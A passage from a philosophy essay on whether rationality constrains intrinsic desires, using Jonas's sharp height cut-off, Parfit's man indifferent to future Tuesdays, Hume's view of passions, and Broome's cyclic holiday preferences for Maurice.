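Teddy's jump makes sense because he wants the leisure so he can watch complete shows. Jonas has no such further purpose. So the essay's argument shows that jumps are consistent with expected utility theory, but Teddy's is not an example of a reasonable jump in intrinsic value.

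To exclude jumps, we would need another axiom. *A Note on the Continuity of Expected Utility Functions* (Hosoya 2023) gives one that is exactly strong enough. Suppose one sequence of lotteries over heights between 150 and 200 cm converges to a lottery *P*, another converges to *Q*, and each lottery in the first sequence is at least as good as the corresponding lottery in the second. Under the axiom, *P* must then be at least as good as *Q*. Jonas violates this. An even chance of 150 or 190 cm is worth 0.5 to him, so he prefers it to 179.9 cm, to 179.99 cm, to 179.999 cm and so on. The axiom therefore requires him to find it at least as good as 180 cm, but he prefers 180 cm, which is worth 1 to him.

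Hosoya proves that preferences between lotteries with finitely many outcomes have a continuous utility function if and only if they satisfy independence and a condition of this kind. The motive is mathematical, since economists often want utility to be a continuous function of quantities like money. This doesn't explain why a rational person should have to satisfy the condition.

One possible reason is that a jump can leave someone with no best option. Nils wants to be as tall as he can be without reaching 180 cm. At height *h*, his utility is (*h* − 150)/30 if *h* is below 180 cm and 0 otherwise. If he can choose any height, he could always have chosen a better one. Any height below 180 cm is worse than the height halfway between it and 180 cm, and heights of 180 cm or more have utility 0, which is less than he would get at 179 cm.

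But Lina would have the same problem if someone offered her any height below 180 cm but not 180 cm. The problem comes from combining certain values with certain sets of options, not from a fault in her utility function. A continuous utility function always has a maximum on a closed range of heights, while a discontinuous one may not. Jonas's does have one, since every height from 180 cm up is best for him. Even Nils has a best option if he can't control his height perfectly. For example, if a machine produces heights with a standard deviation of 0.5 cm around the setting he chooses, he should set it to about 178.7 cm, which leaves a risk of about 0.6% of reaching 180 cm.

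### Is the cut-off arbitrary?

The more common complaint about Jonas is that nothing about 180 cm explains why it should matter so much. The height is a round number in centimetres but about 70.87 in inches. If Jonas had grown up with feet and inches, he would more likely have settled on six feet, which is 182.88 cm.

Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, makes a complaint of this kind about two imaginary men. One cares equally about everything that will happen to him in the next year, and half as much about everything after that. He would rather have three weeks of pain in 13 months' time than two weeks in 11 months' time. Parfit thinks it might be defensible to care less about pain the further off it is, but can't see why a pain in 53 weeks should matter only half as much as one in 52. The other man cares greatly about people who live within a mile of his home and very little about anyone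 else. He gives generously to flood victims within that mile, but not to those a mile and a quarter away. Parfit has no objection to caring more about one's own community, but thinks that this man's concern is irrational because it "draws another arbitrary line".

Jonas also draws an arbitrary line, but his case differs from the first man's. Parfit criticises the first man for treating a pain in 52 weeks differently from an equally bad pain in 53 weeks because of when they happen. The heights 179.99 and 180.01 cm have no such shared badness or goodness, and they differ in the respect that Jonas cares about. We can insist that they are alike in every way that matters only if we assume that it doesn't matter whether someone reaches 180 cm.

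The blog post *examples of irrational desires* (2007) generalizes the objection. It argues that arbitrary ends are irrational because they are ad hoc and fail to treat like cases alike, and that a more unified set of desires would be more rational. In the comments, the blogger allows that arbitrary policies can be fine. For example, a donor who has to stop somewhere might reasonably help only people within a mile. The blogger objects to someone who thinks, at the deepest level, that people beyond that line matter less.

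One commenter replies that we could use the same reasoning to criticise any preference. If it is more coherent to care about everyone's happiness than only about one's own, then it should be more coherent still to care about every organism, and then about every emotion, not just happiness. The simplest preference would be indifference between everything. The blogger answers that some distinctions, such as the one between happiness and misery, really are significant and others aren't.

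This is a reasonable answer, but it changes the objection. The objection is now that Jonas cares about a difference that doesn't deserve his concern, rather than that his desires lack unity, since he has only one. Someone who agrees with Hume will say that this may be some kind of fault, but not a failure of rationality.

It is also unclear how much better Lina's position is. She can't explain why being tall is better than being short, or why every centimetre should count the same. If we round heights to whole centimetres, we can describe her as having fifty concerns like Jonas's, one for each centimetre from 151 to 200, each worth 0.02. At 180 cm she has satisfied thirty of them, so her utility is 0.6. Jonas has just one of these concerns. If it's rational to have all fifty, it would be surprising if having only one were irrational. Spencer similarly assumes that, for each exact degree of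 painfulness, it is rational to care intrinsically about whether something exceeds it. A critic of Jonas can reply that Lina has a single concern with being tall, and that the fifty concerns are just a way of calculating her utility. That may be right, but we can't tell from her utility function, which is the same on both descriptions.

### Whims and records

Even Parfit accepts some very odd desires. Thomas Nagel imagined someone who wants parsley on the moon just because he likes the idea, and Parfit calls this "an excellent whim". On Parfit's view, it would be irrational to want something that is in no respect worth desiring. But Jonas may just like the idea of being at least 180 cm tall, in which case it's hard to see why his whim should be less rational than wanting parsley on the moon.

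Kay observes in *When Reasons Run Out* that philosophers who think reasons never come from our attitudes have to explain why it's rational to choose what we favour, as when someone picks vanilla over chocolate. If liking vanilla is enough to justify wanting it, we need to know why liking an exact height isn't.

The strangeness of a concern does little by itself to settle whether it is rational. Someone might care, for its own sake, whether her glass is at least 65.7% full. Spencer calls this concern bizarre, but adds that philosophers disagree about whether bizarre concerns are irrational. He attributes to Bacon a permissive view of precise matters, on which this concern is rational.

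People also pursue exact thresholds in sports and hobbies. Runners trying to finish a mile in under four minutes would much rather run it in 3:59.9 than 4:00.1. Scottish hillwalkers collect Munros, which are mountains over 3,000 feet, and a hill of 2,999 feet doesn't count. Hardly anyone calls these people irrational, though Parfit suspects that a desire to set the record for time spent in a cave might be.

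These examples give Jonas only limited support. The hillwalker wants to climb the hills on a recognised list. If Hugh Munro had drawn the line at 2,900 feet, she would want to climb hills of 2,950 feet. Her utility function therefore depends on the convention as well as on the heights of the hills, whereas Jonas values 180 cm just as much in worlds where nobody has heard of a centimetre. Records and collections show that a rational person can care a great deal about a tiny physical difference when a convention makes it significant, but not that she can do so without one.

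### Vague desires and steep ones

A different defence of Jonas is that expected utility theory forces people to draw arbitrary lines. Thoma argues that people's attitudes are fuzzier than the theory assumes. Suppose you are choosing between a small flat near nature and a flat in another building that is closer to work but far from nature. The second building has flats of many sizes, and you would clearly prefer the largest to the small flat near nature. According to the theory, there must be an exact size at which you start to prefer the second building. But your desires for space, nature and a short commute may not determine that size, so you might have to pick one.

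Not much depends on that choice, because flats slightly above and below the chosen size are about equally attractive to you. Jonas's cut-off is different, because everything he cares about depends on it. Thoma gives another example that is closer to his. Someone wants a flat with tasteful fixtures, and makes no distinction among tasteful flats or among tasteless ones. She looks at a long row of flats running from clearly tacky to clearly tasteful, in which neighbouring flats differ only by something like an ornate door handle. She would naturally be indifferent between any two neighbours but prefer the last flat to the first, which breaks transitivity. To obey the theory, she has to prefer some flat to its neighbour, and if she still sees only two levels of value, her whole preference for tasteful flats will depend on one door handle.

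Thoma describes two ways of understanding this demand. Rationality may require the agent to give up the vague desire and refine her tastes, or the desire may be fine as it is and she only has to pick arbitrarily when forming preferences for the purpose of choice. On the second view, a rational person can end up with preferences that jump at an arbitrary point. If a utility function summarises preferences, hers has a jump and is rational. If it measures strength of desire, the jump isn't part of her utility function, because the desire behind it is still vague. Thoma admits that such an all-or-nothing desire for tastefulness is very artificial, since most desires come in degrees.

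A ban on sharp concerns also has to specify how sharp is too sharp. Suppose someone's utility is 0 up to a certain distance below 180 cm, then rises in a straight line to 1 at 180 cm. If the distance is 10 cm, her concern is unremarkable. If it's a thousandth of a millimetre, her concern is still continuous, so a ban on jumps alone would permit it. But no tape measure is precise enough to reveal the difference between her concern and Jonas's, and she can explain no better than he can what is special about 180 cm. A critic of Jonas should presumably object to her as well.

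So the ban has to cover steepness, and the critic must say how steep is too steep. If the limit is a tenth of the utility scale per centimetre, then a slope of 0.1 is rational and a slope of 0.101 isn't, which seems as arbitrary as caring about 180 cm. Utilities also have no natural unit, so we can only measure steepness relative to something else, such as the gap between the agent's best and worst worlds. Suppose Jonas has children and comes to care a thousand times more about their welfare than about his height. The jump at 180 cm is now about a thousandth of his scale, even though he still thinks about his height in the same way.

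However, the critic doesn't need an exact limit. We can know that someone is bald without knowing how many hairs a person needs to not be bald, and "too steep" might be vague in the same way, with Jonas as a clear case. This fits Parfit's use of "irrational" to mean open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree. But the argument from steepness does show that continuity can't be the real issue. The critic has to defend the claim that large differences in value must be explained by something in the things valued, which followers of Hume reject.

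### What a ban on jumps would refute

Suppose the critic is right that no rational person has a sharp concern. Strong permissivism is then false, because no rational agent has Jonas's utility function. Propositional permissivism is also false, because any all-or-nothing concern with height must jump from 0 to 1 somewhere, whereas a continuous function would take the values in between. Ranking permissivism is false as well, because Jonas's ranking has only two levels and no continuous function represents it.

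Weak permissivism still holds, at least for height. Lina values any two heights differently, even 180 and 180.001 cm, whose utilities for her differ by 0.00002. Two-way preference also still holds if it's also rational to have the opposite of Lina's utilities and want to be shorter.

To refute the weak claim with an example about height, the critic would have to show that rationality requires indifference between two different heights. She might suggest that a hundredth of a millimetre is too small a difference to care about at all. If so, every rational person must value 150 cm and 150.001 cm equally, and also 150.001 cm and 150.002 cm, and so on. After 50,000 steps, transitivity implies that every rational person is indifferent between 150 cm and 200 cm. So anyone who thinks it's rational to want to be taller has to allow people to care about some differences of a hundredth of a millimetre,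 and can at most limit how much they care.

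## Hume's scratched finger and indifference to pain on future Tuesdays

Jonas's critic has to assume that a large difference in value must be explained by something in the things valued. Hume rejects every claim of this kind in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He thinks someone could prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger, or choose his own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort, without being unreasonable.

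### Hume's two arguments

Millgram (1995), in *Was Hume a Humean?*, finds two arguments in the text. One concerns what reasoning can bring about:

1. All reasoning is either demonstrative, as in mathematics, or probable, as when we learn about causes and effects from experience.
2. Demonstrative reasoning never moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts because he already wants to pay his debts.
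3. Reasoning about causes doesn't either. If we care about neither the cause nor the effect, learning that they are connected leaves us unmoved.
4. So reason alone can't produce an act of will.

Hume infers that reason can't oppose a passion, since only a contrary impulse could do that and reason has none to give.

The other argument bears more directly on permissivism, because it concerns whether a passion can be at fault:

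1. Passions don't represent anything. Someone's anger is just a state she is in, like being thirsty or being more than five feet tall.
2. Only something that represents things, and represents them wrongly, is contrary to reason.
3. So no passion is contrary to reason.

The comparison with height is doubtful, since a desire for a pear is about pears, unlike a person's height, which isn't about anything. But a follower of Hume can grant this, because a desire for a pear isn't a belief that one has a pear, and so it isn't mistaken if there is no pear.

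Hume allows that we call a passion unreasonable when someone fears a thing that doesn't exist, or chooses means that won't achieve her end. But he thinks that, strictly speaking, her judgement is unreasonable, not the passion.

### How much permissivism would follow

Neither of these exceptions removes a utility function from *R*, the set of utility functions that rational agents could have. Utility functions represent intrinsic concerns, and if someone stops wanting a pear on learning that it is sour, the desire for the pear was not intrinsic. Even if some agents have a utility function because of a mistake, it still belongs to *R* as long as one possible agent could have it without having made a mistake.

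Hume's argument is about single passions, but a combination of passions doesn't represent anything either. If something can be contrary to reason only by misrepresenting, then no combination of passions is contrary to reason, and strong permissivism is true.

The argument also implies more than most strong permissivists want. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function represents her preferences, but she needn't believe anything false, so by this argument she isn't irrational either. A philosopher who wants to criticise her without criticising anyone's ends has to accept that preferences can have some fault other than misrepresentation, and then explain why a single desire can't have that fault.

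Critics mostly attack the premise that only misrepresentation is contrary to reason. Parfit objects that there are reasons for acting as well as reasons for believing. Millgram thinks the premises of both arguments beg the question. Anyone who believes in practical reasoning will say it is a third kind of reasoning. They may also ask why a mental state can't both respond to the world and guide action, as emotions seem to do.

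Hubin suggests, but rejects, a reply on Hume's behalf, that an action is irrational only when it comes from irrational beliefs about its effects. A gambler might know that the spins of a roulette wheel are independent, and want only to win as much as she can, yet bet as if a run of reds made black more likely. Her bet is irrational even though her beliefs are not. So Hume's argument is unsound. His conclusion about ends could still be true, because the gambler's fault is in how she pursues her end.

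Hume may not have agreed that the gambler is irrational. On Millgram's reading, Hume rejected all practical reasoning, including reasoning from ends to means. On that view, someone who wants a persimmon only for its taste, and still wants it after learning that it is unripe and chalky, makes no mistake. *Against All Reason?* (Finlay 2009) defends scepticism about the instrumental norm, the supposed requirement of reason to take the means to our ends. *Kantian Tunes on a Humean Instrument* (Radcliffe 1997) argues that Hume did have an instrumental theory of practical reasoning, and *Humean Rationality* (2025) argues that his theory was richer than that. If Millgram is right, people who hold the popular view that reason governs means but not ends can't use Hume's arguments to support it, because those arguments would also imply that reason doesn't govern means.

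### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known counterexample to Hume is a man who cares equally about the quality of his experiences on every future day except Tuesdays. During a Tuesday he minds pain as anyone does. But he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday, so he would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He has no strange beliefs that explain this choice, and he knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that the calendar is a convention.

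Suppose today is Sunday, and count mild pain as 1 and agony as 10. The man's utility for a world is minus the total pain he suffers on days other than Tuesday. When Tuesday arrives he counts that day's pain as well. If we assume that he minds past pains as much as present ones, his utilities are:

| | On Sunday | On Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| No pain | 0 | 0 |
| Mild pain on Monday | −1 | −1 |
| Agony on Tuesday | 0 | −10 |
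| Both | −1 | −11 |

The second column is also what an ordinary person's utilities might be all week.

On Sunday, the man's preferences between lotteries over these worlds satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The expected utility of a lottery is −*p*, where *p* is the probability that he has pain on Monday, so he prefers whichever lottery has the smaller *p*. This ranking is complete and transitive because the order of numbers is. If we mix each of two lotteries with a third in the same proportions, the one with the smaller *p* still has the smaller *p*, so independence holds. If one lottery's *p* lies between those of two others, some mixture of those two has that *p*, so continuity holds. His preferences on Tuesday also satisfy the axioms, because he again ranks lotteries by expected utility, with a fixed utility for each world.

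The man who cares mainly about people within a mile of his home is equally coherent. His utility might be −(*N* + 0.01 × *F*), where *N* is the amount of suffering within the mile and *F* is the amount beyond it. Parfit thinks that a man who cared about nobody else would be deplorable but perhaps not irrational. Oddly, this implies that if such a man came to care about his neighbours up to exactly a mile away, he would become less rational, even though he would be a better man.

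### Reasons from desires and reasons from objects

Parfit says that the first man prefers agony on Tuesday simply because it will be on a Tuesday, and that this is no reason to prefer it. To prefer the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational. Parfit objects to treating equally bad pains differently because of when or where they occur, not to having odd likes and dislikes. People who can't stand squeaking chalk but don't mind very similar noises aren't irrational.

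The charge of arbitrariness could be a complaint about coherence, since the man's preferences would be more uniform without the exception for Tuesdays. The blog post *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010) associates this version of the charge with the philosopher Michael Smith and contrasts it with Parfit's. In *On What Matters*, Parfit holds that a preference between two things is arbitrary if nothing about them gives us a reason for it. On this account, we have to know which facts give reasons before we can tell whether a distinction is arbitrary, because the pattern of someone's preferences doesn't settle it.

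Hubin replies that a distinction is arbitrary only relative to a point of view. The distinction between my pain and yours may be arbitrary from the moral point of view, but not from that of prudence. The exception for Tuesdays is arbitrary from the point of view of prudence, but not from that of the man's own desires. So Parfit would have to show that every rational person must take up some point of view from which the exception is arbitrary, and Hubin thinks he hasn't.

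Hubin also doubts that the rest of us could give the kind of reason demanded of the man. If the man explained that Tuesdays are special, his basic concern would be with whatever made them special. The same would be true if anyone else explained a basic desire, such as the desire to avoid pain on Wednesdays.

Parfit would answer that we do have a reason to avoid agony, because of what agony is like. This is part of a more general dispute between what Kay calls "subjectivists", who think that reasons come from what a person favours and disfavours, and "objectivists", who think that they come from features of the things themselves. An objectivist would say that the man ignores a reason that is just as strong on Tuesday as on Wednesday. A subjectivist who counts only present desires has to say that on Sunday the man has no reason to avoid Tuesday's agony, which is hard to believe.

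Some subjectivists might say that future desires give present reasons, so the man has a reason now to avoid the pain because on Tuesday he will desperately want it to stop. In the abstract of a talk at LSE, Lin argues that subjectivists can't say this without accepting something otherwise implausible. The proposal also wouldn't apply to someone who still doesn't care about the pain when Tuesday comes.

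Objectivists have trouble with simple matters of taste, such as the choice between vanilla and chocolate. Parfit says we should choose the flavour we like because it will give us more pleasure. But Kay describes David Sobel's dilemma for this explanation. If pleasure is an experience together with a liking for it, the reason seems to depend on the liking. If pleasure is a feeling with a certain quality, whether or not one likes it, then people have a reason to seek a feeling they don't care for.

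The dilemma weakens Parfit's verdict on the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays less. Even if pain is bad only because the sufferer hates it, the man will hate agony on Tuesday as much as he would on Wednesday. Parfit needs to claim only that the man ought to take this into account now. Hume's followers deny that too, but it is a weaker claim than that the value of pain does not depend on anyone's attitudes.

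### Street's defence

Sharon Street's paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) argues that the man seems less irrational once we imagine him in detail. According to *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a blog post that criticises the paper, Street considers a version of him who is indifferent to Tuesday pain at all times, even on Tuesdays. Her example is "Indy", whose psychology changes in a regular cycle, perhaps because of a peculiar evolutionary history. On Tuesdays Indy feels pain but is detached from it, as a Buddhist monk might be when walking on hot coals. He doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, so, unsurprisingly, he doesn't dread it beforehand.

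The post objects that Indy may not care about Tuesdays at all, only about how his pains feel. If someone locked him in a dungeon without a calendar, he would notice one day that he had stopped minding pain, and infer that it was Tuesday. To test this, the post offers him a choice between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine produces both experiences, and on Tuesday it also makes him believe that it is Wednesday, or prevents his detachment in some other way. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he isn't indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, the post argues, he no longer seems reasonable.

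The objection succeeds against using Indy to defend the Tuesday utility function. If he chooses Wednesday, his utility is minus his total suffering on all days, like an ordinary hedonist's, and only his constitution is unusual. But if he chooses Tuesday, the post's only argument against him is the intuition that his choice is irrational, which a follower of Hume can reject.

We can also describe someone without Indy's detachment. This man hates Tuesday's pain while it lasts and knows what day it is, but even then he gives it no weight in ranking worlds. During an operation on Tuesday, the surgeon offers to stop if he will accept a mild pain on Wednesday instead. Still in pain, he declines. People getting tattoos also put up with pain they dislike, but they do it for the sake of the tattoo. The description is consistent, but the added detail doesn't make his indifference seem any more sensible.

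Street's defence of Indy doesn't carry over to the man who cares only about people within a mile, because flood victims further away suffer just as much whatever he feels about them. His case is therefore a clearer test of whether drawing an arbitrary line is irrational in itself.

### When Tuesday comes

Parfit's original man does change his mind when Tuesday comes. Suppose that on Monday he has an appointment for the mild operation on Wednesday, and the hospital offers to replace it with the agonising operation on Tuesday for a fee worth 0.1 to him. He pays, because this raises his utility from −1 to −0.1. On Tuesday morning the hospital offers to move the operation back for the same fee. Keeping the Tuesday operation now has a utility of −10 for him, and moving it has a utility of −1.1, so he pays again. He has then paid two fees and is back to his original appointment.

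He can avoid this if he predicts on Monday that he will cancel the Tuesday operation, since he would then have no reason to pay for it. But he would pay for a contract that he couldn't cancel. As the post on Street puts it, his earlier and later selves would be at war, with the earlier ones plotting to make sure the Tuesday self suffers.

Parfit objects to preferring agony to mild pain because of the day on which it falls, not to this conflict, which may still be a fault. The man who stays indifferent during Tuesdays never changes his mind, but he still has that preference. Preferences can also reverse without a strange attitude to weekdays, as many people's do about dental appointments. Someone might divide the badness of every pain by one plus the number of days until it happens. Ten days beforehand, she prefers a pain of 2 on the tenth day to a pain of 3 on the eleventh, because 2/11 is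 less than 3/12. When the tenth day arrives, she compares 2 with 3/2 and prefers to postpone.

Smartt (2021), in *Arbitrariness Arguments against Temporal Discounting*, discusses Craig Callender's defence of non-exponential discount rates, which can produce reversals like hers. Anyone who accepts that defence can't condemn Parfit's man merely for changing his mind.

A utility function represents someone's values at one time, so the man's reversal between Monday and Tuesday can't show that his function on either day is irrational. Someone could have either function for life without reversing.

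Some people who neglect a future pain may still have an ordinary utility function. *The Humean Theory of Practical Irrationality* distinguishes the standing strength of a desire from how strongly it moves someone at a given moment, which vivid experiences can distort. If a man has a standing desire to avoid pain, including pain on Tuesdays, but the thought of pain on a future Tuesday doesn't move him until the day arrives, even a Humean can call his choices irrational, because he would be failing to act on his own utilities.

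### Weekdays and the two claims

If nobody could rationally have the Sunday utilities of Parfit's man, strong permissivism is false. Imagining someone with a better reason for ignoring Tuesdays doesn't save the view. Suppose a nun has vowed to give her Tuesdays to God, and thinks her suffering on those days is no longer her concern. She presumably cares about her Tuesday pains in worlds where she never took the vow. Parfit's man ignores his in every world, so the two have different utility functions.

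This case threatens the weak claim much less. To refute weak permissivism, a critic needs two worlds that everyone has to value equally. The man is indifferent between a world with no pain and a world with agony on Tuesday, but ordinary people value these worlds differently. If he is making a mistake, it is partly that he values two worlds equally when he shouldn't.

Parfit's diagnosis might still supply such a pair. He says in *Interview Derek Parfit* (1995) that postponing an ordeal makes it no less painful and no less ours, so the delay itself is no reason to postpone it. Smartt quotes a general principle from Meghan Sullivan: "At any given time, a prudentially rational agent's preferences are insensitive to arbitrary differences". If the day a pain falls on is always an arbitrary difference, everyone must be indifferent between an hour's pain on Thursday and an equally bad hour on Friday.

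But people can easily have reasons to care which day a pain falls on. A father may want to be free from pain at his daughter's wedding on Friday, for its own sake and not only because the pain would distract him. A devout Christian might prefer to suffer on the Friday because it is the day of the crucifixion. Parfit accepts that someone may choose the worse of two pains as a penance. Like the nun's vow, these concerns depend on what else happens on the day, so they don't justify a utility function that treats a weekday specially in every world, though the weak claim doesn't require one.

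A critic could compare two worlds that differ only in whether people call the day of the pain "Monday" or "Tuesday". Someone could prefer one of these worlds only on a whim, such as liking the idea of having all her worst days on Mondays. Kay argues on the objectivists' behalf that when reasons don't settle a choice, rationality permits us to go by what we favour. But if this whim affects her utilities, it must do more than break ties. Suppose it is worth 0.01 to her, on a scale where agony is 10. She then prefers a pain of 10.005 on a "Monday" to a pain of 10 on a "Tuesday", which is a tiny version of the preference that Parfit condemns. A critic who thinks the weak claim fails here must say that her whim, unlike the wish for parsley on the moon, isn't worth even the slightest extra pain.

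## A cyclic preference among three holidays, and how finely to divide outcomes

Most followers of Hume don't accept everything that his argument about misrepresentation implies. They won't criticise anyone's ends, but they do criticise people whose preferences form a cycle. In *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), the philosopher John Broome calls them moderate Humeans. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference is irrational and adds no further requirement. A moderate Humean agrees about any single preference but thinks that rationality rules out some combinations, such as cycles. Another example is preferring the action whose result one likes less, when one has no preference between the actions apart from their results.

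Broome argues that nobody can stay moderate, because transitivity doesn't constrain preferences unless rationality also requires people to be indifferent between certain outcomes. Weak permissivists deny that rationality ever requires this, so Broome's argument threatens the weak claim in a way that the examples of Jonas's height and the man who ignores future Tuesdays did not.

### Maurice's three choices

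Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells Broome's example of a man called Maurice, who has three preferences:

- He would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him.
- He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him.
- He would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because staying at home would be cowardly.

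He thinks choosing Rome over the mountains is cultured rather than cowardly. His preferences are cyclic, so no utility function represents them.

But Maurice doesn't seem irrational. The usual way to defend him is to divide "home" into two outcomes, according to what he turned down:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

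These numbers fit all three of his choices, and the cycle disappears. Home beats Rome 3 to 2, Rome beats mountaineering 2 to 1, and mountaineering beats home 1 to 0.

The new description also affects what else Maurice should prefer. Suppose he has just turned down Rome and expects to spend the week at home, which is worth 3 to him. A friend is thinking of inviting him to go climbing. If the friend asks, Maurice will go, and his week will be worth only 1. So he should be willing to give up something worth almost 2 to stop the friend from asking, unless he thinks that avoiding the question is also cowardly. Someone who made up the story about cowardice to excuse cyclic preferences would have no such preference.

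Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, gives a similar example from the economist Amartya Sen. A host offers a guest two pieces of fruit and will eat whichever one is left. The guest takes a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple, but politely takes the small apple over the big one. These choices form a cycle if the outcomes are just pieces of fruit, but not if they include being rude to one's host.

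### Broome's argument

The problem with this defence is that it works for everyone. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who is choosing between shares in Fiat, Renault and Volkswagen and only wants a high return. Yet he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen, hates the idea of buying Volkswagen when he could have Renault, and likes the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Renault. So he prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. Dividing "Fiat" in two, as we divided "home", makes his preferences transitive too, even though they seem plainly irrational.

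We can remove the cycle without knowing anything about the options. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we replace A with two outcomes, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C", and put the first at the top of her ranking and the second at the bottom.

Mamou reconstructs Broome's argument in seven steps, which go roughly like this:

1. Rational preferences are transitive.
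2. Maurice seems to be rational, but his preferences among the three holidays are not transitive.
3. We can resolve the conflict by dividing the outcomes more finely.
4. If any difference may divide outcomes, we can do the same for every cycle, and transitivity forbids nothing.
5. To prevent this, we must either refuse to count some differences as making different outcomes, or count them but say that rationality requires indifference between the outcomes.
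6. A moderate Humean can't accept either remedy, because each denies people a preference that might be consistent with all their others.
7. So a moderate Humean has to let people have any pattern of preferences among the things they actually choose between, as an extreme Humean does.

Broome calls a preference between two things "practical" if a person could have to choose between them. The moderate Humean's rule about means can be evaded in the same way as transitivity, since anyone who picks the worse means can say that she likes them for their own sake.

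### Six outcomes

The table above still treats Rome as a single outcome, whichever alternative Maurice turned down. If what he turns down can make a difference to staying at home, it can also make a difference to the other holidays. Let "H/R" stand for staying at home having turned down Rome, and so on. Maurice's preferences are then:

- H/R over R/H
- R/M over M/R
- M/H over H/M

Maurice's three choices involve six outcomes, and none of them occurs in more than one choice. Transitivity constrains preferences only when two of them have an outcome in common, so it doesn't constrain these three. Offering him all three holidays at once doesn't help, because staying at home would then mean having turned down both Rome and the mountains, which is a seventh outcome.

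Suppose rationality required Maurice to be indifferent between two outcomes whenever they involved the same holiday and differed only in which alternative he had turned down. He would then prefer H/R to R/H, be indifferent between R/H and R/M, prefer R/M to M/R, be indifferent between M/R and M/H, prefer M/H to H/M, and be indifferent between H/M and H/R. His preferences would again form a cycle, and this time he couldn't remove it by redescribing the outcomes.

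Each of these requirements would directly contradict weak permissivism as well as strong permissivism. H/R and H/M are different outcomes, because Maurice turned down a different holiday in each, yet everybody would have to value them equally.

According to Filipović, Broome would let Maurice distinguish between the two ways of staying at home if turning down the mountains really is cowardly, because the cowardice makes that outcome worse. The requirements of indifference apply when no such fact justifies a preference, which is presumably the case with Herb's shares.

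### Another way to give transitivity force

Broome's two remedies are not the only possible ones. If Maurice has a utility function *u* over the six outcomes, we can add up his three preferences to get

*u*(H/R) + *u*(R/M) + *u*(M/H) > *u*(R/H) + *u*(M/R) + *u*(H/M).

Someone whose cycle ran in the opposite direction would have the opposite inequality. So we could forbid both cycles by requiring the two sums to be equal for every rational agent. This doesn't require anybody to value any two outcomes equally.

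For example, suppose that the utility of an outcome must be a number for what the agent does plus a number for what she turned down. The two sums are then equal, because each contains the numbers for doing and for turning down each of the three things. A rational agent can still be proud of having turned down Rome, and so prefer H/R to H/M. Any two of the six outcomes differ in what the agent does or in what she turned down, so some rational agent values them differently. Weak permissivism is therefore true in this example. But transitivity still constrains choices, because anyone who would choose home over Rome and Rome over mountaineering must also choose home over mountaineering.

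This rule is no help to a Humean, since it excludes many utility functions. It is also stricter about Maurice than Broome is. Maurice is ashamed of turning down the mountains to stay at home, but not of turning them down to go to Rome. Under the rule, the value of turning down the mountains can't depend on what he does instead. It would be odd if rationality allowed pride in turning down Rome but not this kind of shame. We could, however, apply the rule only to choices like Herb's and not to Maurice's.

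So the threat of emptiness is a problem for strong permissivism, because some utility functions must be irrational if transitivity is to limit people's practical preferences. But it doesn't by itself refute weak permissivism. To show that rationality sometimes requires indifference, Broome needs the further premise that some differences between outcomes can't justify any preference.

### Outcomes that nobody can offer together

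A moderate Humean might reply that transitivity doesn't apply only to practical preferences. Mamou describes a version of this reply by James Dreier, who would ask Maurice to compare staying at home having turned down Rome with going mountaineering. Nobody can offer Maurice this choice, since if mountaineering were the alternative he wouldn't be turning down Rome, but he can still have a preference. Dreier thinks Maurice's cycle of choices is justified if he prefers staying at home in that comparison, but that he is irrational if he hadn't noticed the cycle or doesn't care how the options are related.

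Mamou objects that this is the wrong test. Mauricette, for example, makes the same three choices as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she loves Rome even more. But going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. She seems as reasonable as Maurice, but she fails Dreier's test because she would rather go to the mountains than stay at home whatever she had turned down.

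We can repair the test by rearranging the inequality above:

[*u*(H/R) − *u*(H/M)] + [*u*(R/M) − *u*(R/H)] + [*u*(M/H) − *u*(M/R)] > 0

At least one of the three brackets must be positive. For Maurice it is the one about home, and for Mauricette it is the one about Rome. Someone who makes these choices but doesn't think that what she turned down makes any of the holidays better or worse has inconsistent preferences, however finely we divide the outcomes. Mamou worries that a test of this kind would burden people with too many strange comparisons, but with three options there are only three.

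Mamou also thinks that a person could pass Dreier's test without being justified. Mamou's example is Alanis, who is like Mauricette except that her relief at not being homesick in Rome makes her prefer H/R to mountaineering. Mamou says that this preference doesn't explain her choices. That may be so, but if mountaineering is the same to her whatever she turned down, she prefers H/R to mountaineering and mountaineering to H/M. Her preferences are then consistent, and a moderate Humean requires nothing more of them.

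Broome answers this kind of reply by saying that the Humean still has to accept "that rationality does not constrain practical preferences" (quoted in Mamou). If we know only what Maurice chooses, we can never show that he is irrational. In *Ethics out of Economics*, Broome (1999) defines preference by what a person would choose, which is hard to apply to outcomes that can't be alternatives to each other. But if preference is a judgement of desirability, Maurice can easily compare a week at home without shame and a week at home with it. His willingness to pay to avoid his friend's invitation would be some evidence of how he compares them.

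### Choices under risk

Gambles can provide more evidence of the same kind. Suppose Maurice has to book through one of two travel agents, who will make him a single offer. The first has an 80% chance of offering him Rome and a 20% chance of offering him mountaineering, and for the second the chances are reversed. He can decline whichever offer he gets and stay at home. He knows he would turn down Rome and accept mountaineering. With the utilities in the table, the first agent is worth 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6 to him, and the second is worth 1.4.

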